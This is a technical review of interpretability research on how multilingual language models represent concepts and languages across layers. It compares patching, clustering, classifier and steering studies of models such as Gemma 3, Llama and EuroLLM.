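Evidence from a commercial model fits either account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary by the blogger Willison (2025), the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Martins and Dunn cite this research as evidence both for language-neutral middle layers and for reasoning in English.

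### Shared concepts during training

Models might start with separate concepts for each language and merge them later in training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for this change by patching concepts in 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 noun pairs and required the whole word to be right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured only its first token. In one example, the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. After the researchers patch in an average state for "mill" from other language pairs, the model writes "moulin", French for "mill".

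Throughout training, patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, for most pairs of languages. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early. But training covered 4 trillion tokens, so the snapshots would be about 150 billion tokens apart if they were evenly spaced. The model could have started with separate concepts for each language and developed shared ones before the first snapshot.

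Alignment with the shared concepts varied by language. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. Of the three languages, Russian made up the smallest share of the training text.

In one control, Körner and colleagues took states from prompts in which the model copied an English word, instead of averaging over languages. If the middle layers worked with English words, these states should have been the best source whatever the output language. They had an early advantage when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than averages that excluded English, and sometimes did worse. This is only moderate evidence against a detour through English, because averaging may have helped the mixed states by removing noise. The result also may not apply to models like Llama-2, whose training text was about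 90% English, compared with at most half for EuroLLM.

Körner and colleagues also read the translations and found that patching did not always improve the model's ability to translate. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM sometimes translated it as the fruit, but patching in an average over languages with different words for the two steered it to "attorney", the expected answer. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged until patching made it write "tower". Some of the improvement Dumas and colleagues reported may have the same cause, although they accepted several translations for each concept.

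### From an English default to the target language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used whole sentences to separate the content of a translation from its language. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but poorly in another. For example, it might do well from Hindi into English but poorly from Kashmiri into English. In each of 22 such contrasts, they copied a state from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. They always did this at the last token of the prompt, which follows the name of the target language.

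They compared four kinds of patch:

- The matched state comes from the same sentence in the successful direction.
- The shuffled state comes from another sentence in that direction.
- The mean state is the average over all sentences in that direction.
- The mean difference is the average successful state minus the average failing one, which they added to the sentence's own state.

Only the matched state carries information about the sentence from the successful run. If all four patches have the same effect, that information can't be the cause.

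The main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In six contrasts, translation into English succeeded and translation into another language failed. The table shows how much each patch improved the output's chrF++ score against the English reference translation. chrF++ measures character and word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
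| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four jump together because the model has switched to English. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the contrast. At this depth, the patch seems to push the model towards English in general and to carry almost no information about the sentence.

The matched state gained an advantage over the shuffled one at layer 17, with an improvement of 36.1 points against 31.8. Seven contrasts gave a cleaner test because the target language was the same in both directions, so no switch of language was possible. In these contrasts, the gap between the matched and shuffled states grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. Both gaps were statistically significant, but the one at layer 16 only barely, so a little content may already be present at that layer.

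A reading comprehension experiment located content at the same layer. Qian and Scherrer collected 943 multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When they patched in the matched state, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean states, accuracy never exceeded about 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

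The "content" in this test may be only the letter of the right option, so the test doesn't show that the last token holds the meaning of the passage. Since the letters are the same in every language, the test also can't confirm that the model switches to English first.

When outputs could be switched into a language other than English, the switch usually began only around layers 22 to 24 and happened less often. Up to 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, but at most 12% switched from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens showed a similar order. During translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English words, such as function words, rose from 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 near the top. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters became likely only from layer 24.

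This order seems to conflict with the finding that Llama 2 settles on Italian before it settles on the concept. One possible explanation is that Qian and Scherrer's early signal covers more than English, since they also describe it as a default towards well-resourced languages in Latin script, which would include Italian. Repeating Dumas and colleagues' experiment with Chinese as the patched output language would test this.

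### Two more models and the limits of the patch

Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. The table gives the layer at which each effect appears.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The separation is less clear in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched state already did 0.7 points better than the shuffled one, a small but statistically significant difference compared with the total effect of 46.6 points. The bottom row is the least certain because it comes from the two pairs of closely related languages, for which few of Gemma's outputs switched.

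The experiment shows what the last token's state can change, but not where the model computes it. If other positions also carry information about the target language, later layers can restore it after the patch. So a failed patch is weak evidence that the information is absent, as Qian and Scherrer acknowledge.

They also applied the patch only while the model produced its first new token. If that token is clearly English, the model continues from an English beginning, so this brief change can determine the language of the whole sentence. Swedish and Nynorsk sentences can begin with the same word, so changing the first token may not determine which of the two languages follows. That may be one reason so few outputs switched between related languages.

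### Language identity at every depth

Martins and Dunn measured the model's states without intervening on them. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the states of all the tokens in each sentence at each of the model's 16 layers. They then computed a centre for each language and checked which centre each sentence was nearest to.

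At layers 1, 8 and 16, 99% of Portuguese and French sentences were nearest to their own language's centre. The figure for Spanish was also 99%, except at layer 8, where it was 98%. TED talks gave similar results. If the middle layers held only content, a sentence and its translations should be equally far from any given centre. Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organising the states throughout the model.

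Their percentages don't support that much. Write a Spanish sentence as $c+s$ and its Portuguese translation as $c+p$, where $c$ is the shared content. Because every sentence occurs in both languages, the average content $\bar c$ is the same for both, and the centres are $\bar c+s$ and $\bar c+p$. If content varies only in directions perpendicular to $s-p$, the squared distances from the Spanish sentence to the two centres are

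$$\lVert c-\bar c\rVert^2\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert c-\bar c\rVert^2+\lVert s-p\rVert^2$$

The Spanish centre is always nearer, however small the difference between the languages. For example, suppose content is either 10 or −10 on one axis, and language is 0.1 for Spanish and −0.1 for Portuguese on another. A Spanish sentence is 0.2 away from its translation and 20 away from a Spanish sentence with different content. Every sentence would pass the test, although almost all the variation in this space comes from content. Martins and Dunn used cosine distance, which gives the same result in this example.

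A stricter test would check whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences in its own language. One passage of their paper describes such a comparison, but the method and the results headings refer to centres.

The centres also fit some other texts badly. Martins and Dunn wrote roughly 70 short items based on news text, each with one sentence that could be Portuguese or Spanish and another that made the language clear. All the Portuguese items were nearest to the Portuguese centre at layer 8, but 97% of them were nearest to the French centre at layer 16.

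In a broader test, Martins and Dunn trained a linear classifier on each layer to recognise the language of a sentence, using 5,000 sentences from each of about 200 languages. They measured its performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sentences and wrong labels. The average F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and at least 0.88 at every layer. Thai scored close to 1, perhaps because no other language in the set uses the Thai script. Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.76.

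This is convincing evidence that a classifier can detect the language at every depth. But the words of a sentence usually identify its language, and the residual stream at each token starts from that token's embedding. Unless later layers cancel the embeddings, an average over tokens will keep some trace of the original words. The score was highest in the first layer, where the model has done the least processing.

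Another experiment suggests that the middle layers hold more than these traces. Martins and Dunn placed a Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before an ambiguous one and averaged the model's states over the tokens of the ambiguous sentence only. This average moved towards the language of the preceding sentence, although the ambiguous sentence itself had not changed. It moved more in the middle layers than in the first and last, so the middle layers take in information about language from the context.

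### Why both results can hold

Martins and Dunn say their findings directly contradict earlier reports of language-neutral middle layers, but also say that shared concepts may exist in those layers. Their findings and shared concepts would be compatible if, as Dumas and colleagues assumed, the model's internal representation is the sum of a concept part and a language part. A classifier could identify the language from the language part, while later layers use the concept part to produce an answer in any language.

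The experiments also examined different states and even different languages.

| | Qian and Scherrer | Martins and Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| State | Last token of the prompt | Average over a sentence's tokens |
| Language in question | The one the model should write | The one the text is in |
| Evidence | Change in the output after a patch | Distances and classifier scores |
| Models | 4 to 9 billion weights | 1 billion weights |

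When Gemma translates from Hindi into English, the states at the Hindi words can remain recognisably Hindi while the state at the last token already favours English. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect the Hindi words. But the last token is the same punctuation mark in every prompt, so its state contains little information about language until attention brings some there.

Even information at the last token may have little influence on the output. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder to study the directions that separate Nynorsk from Swedish and Ukrainian from Russian in layers 24 and 25. Fifty of the autoencoder's features captured 91–95% of each direction, so the distinction is easy to find, but patching the entire state at those layers switched only 6–7% of outputs to the other language, compared with 0–3% without a patch.

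The early switch to English showed the opposite pattern. Adding the mean difference moved most outputs into English, but fifty features captured only about half of that direction at layers 15 and 16. Changing the features that the researchers had linked to particular languages did not cause a switch. So, as with the probes for other properties, how clearly a property shows up in a state is a poor guide to how much it controls.

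Language information influences performance in some upper layers. In *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026) slightly weakened neurons that several languages share and adjusted those specific to one language, in layers 24 to 29 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 20 to 25 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 5.3 points on all five tests in both models, while states in other languages generally became less similar to English ones. This suggests that these layers don't work best with states close to English. The models could still reason in English earlier, though, because these layers are near the top, where a model that had done so would already be switching to the target language.

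There is no comparable evidence for the language identity that Martins and Dunn found in the middle of Llama 3.2 1B. One could remove the directions that separate the language centres at layer 8 and give the model questions in Portuguese. If it still answered correctly in Portuguese, those directions would not be necessary for either the content or the output language. If it answered correctly but in Spanish, they would help determine the output language. If it stopped answering correctly, that would suggest that they are needed for content too, provided that removing other directions of the same size did less harm.
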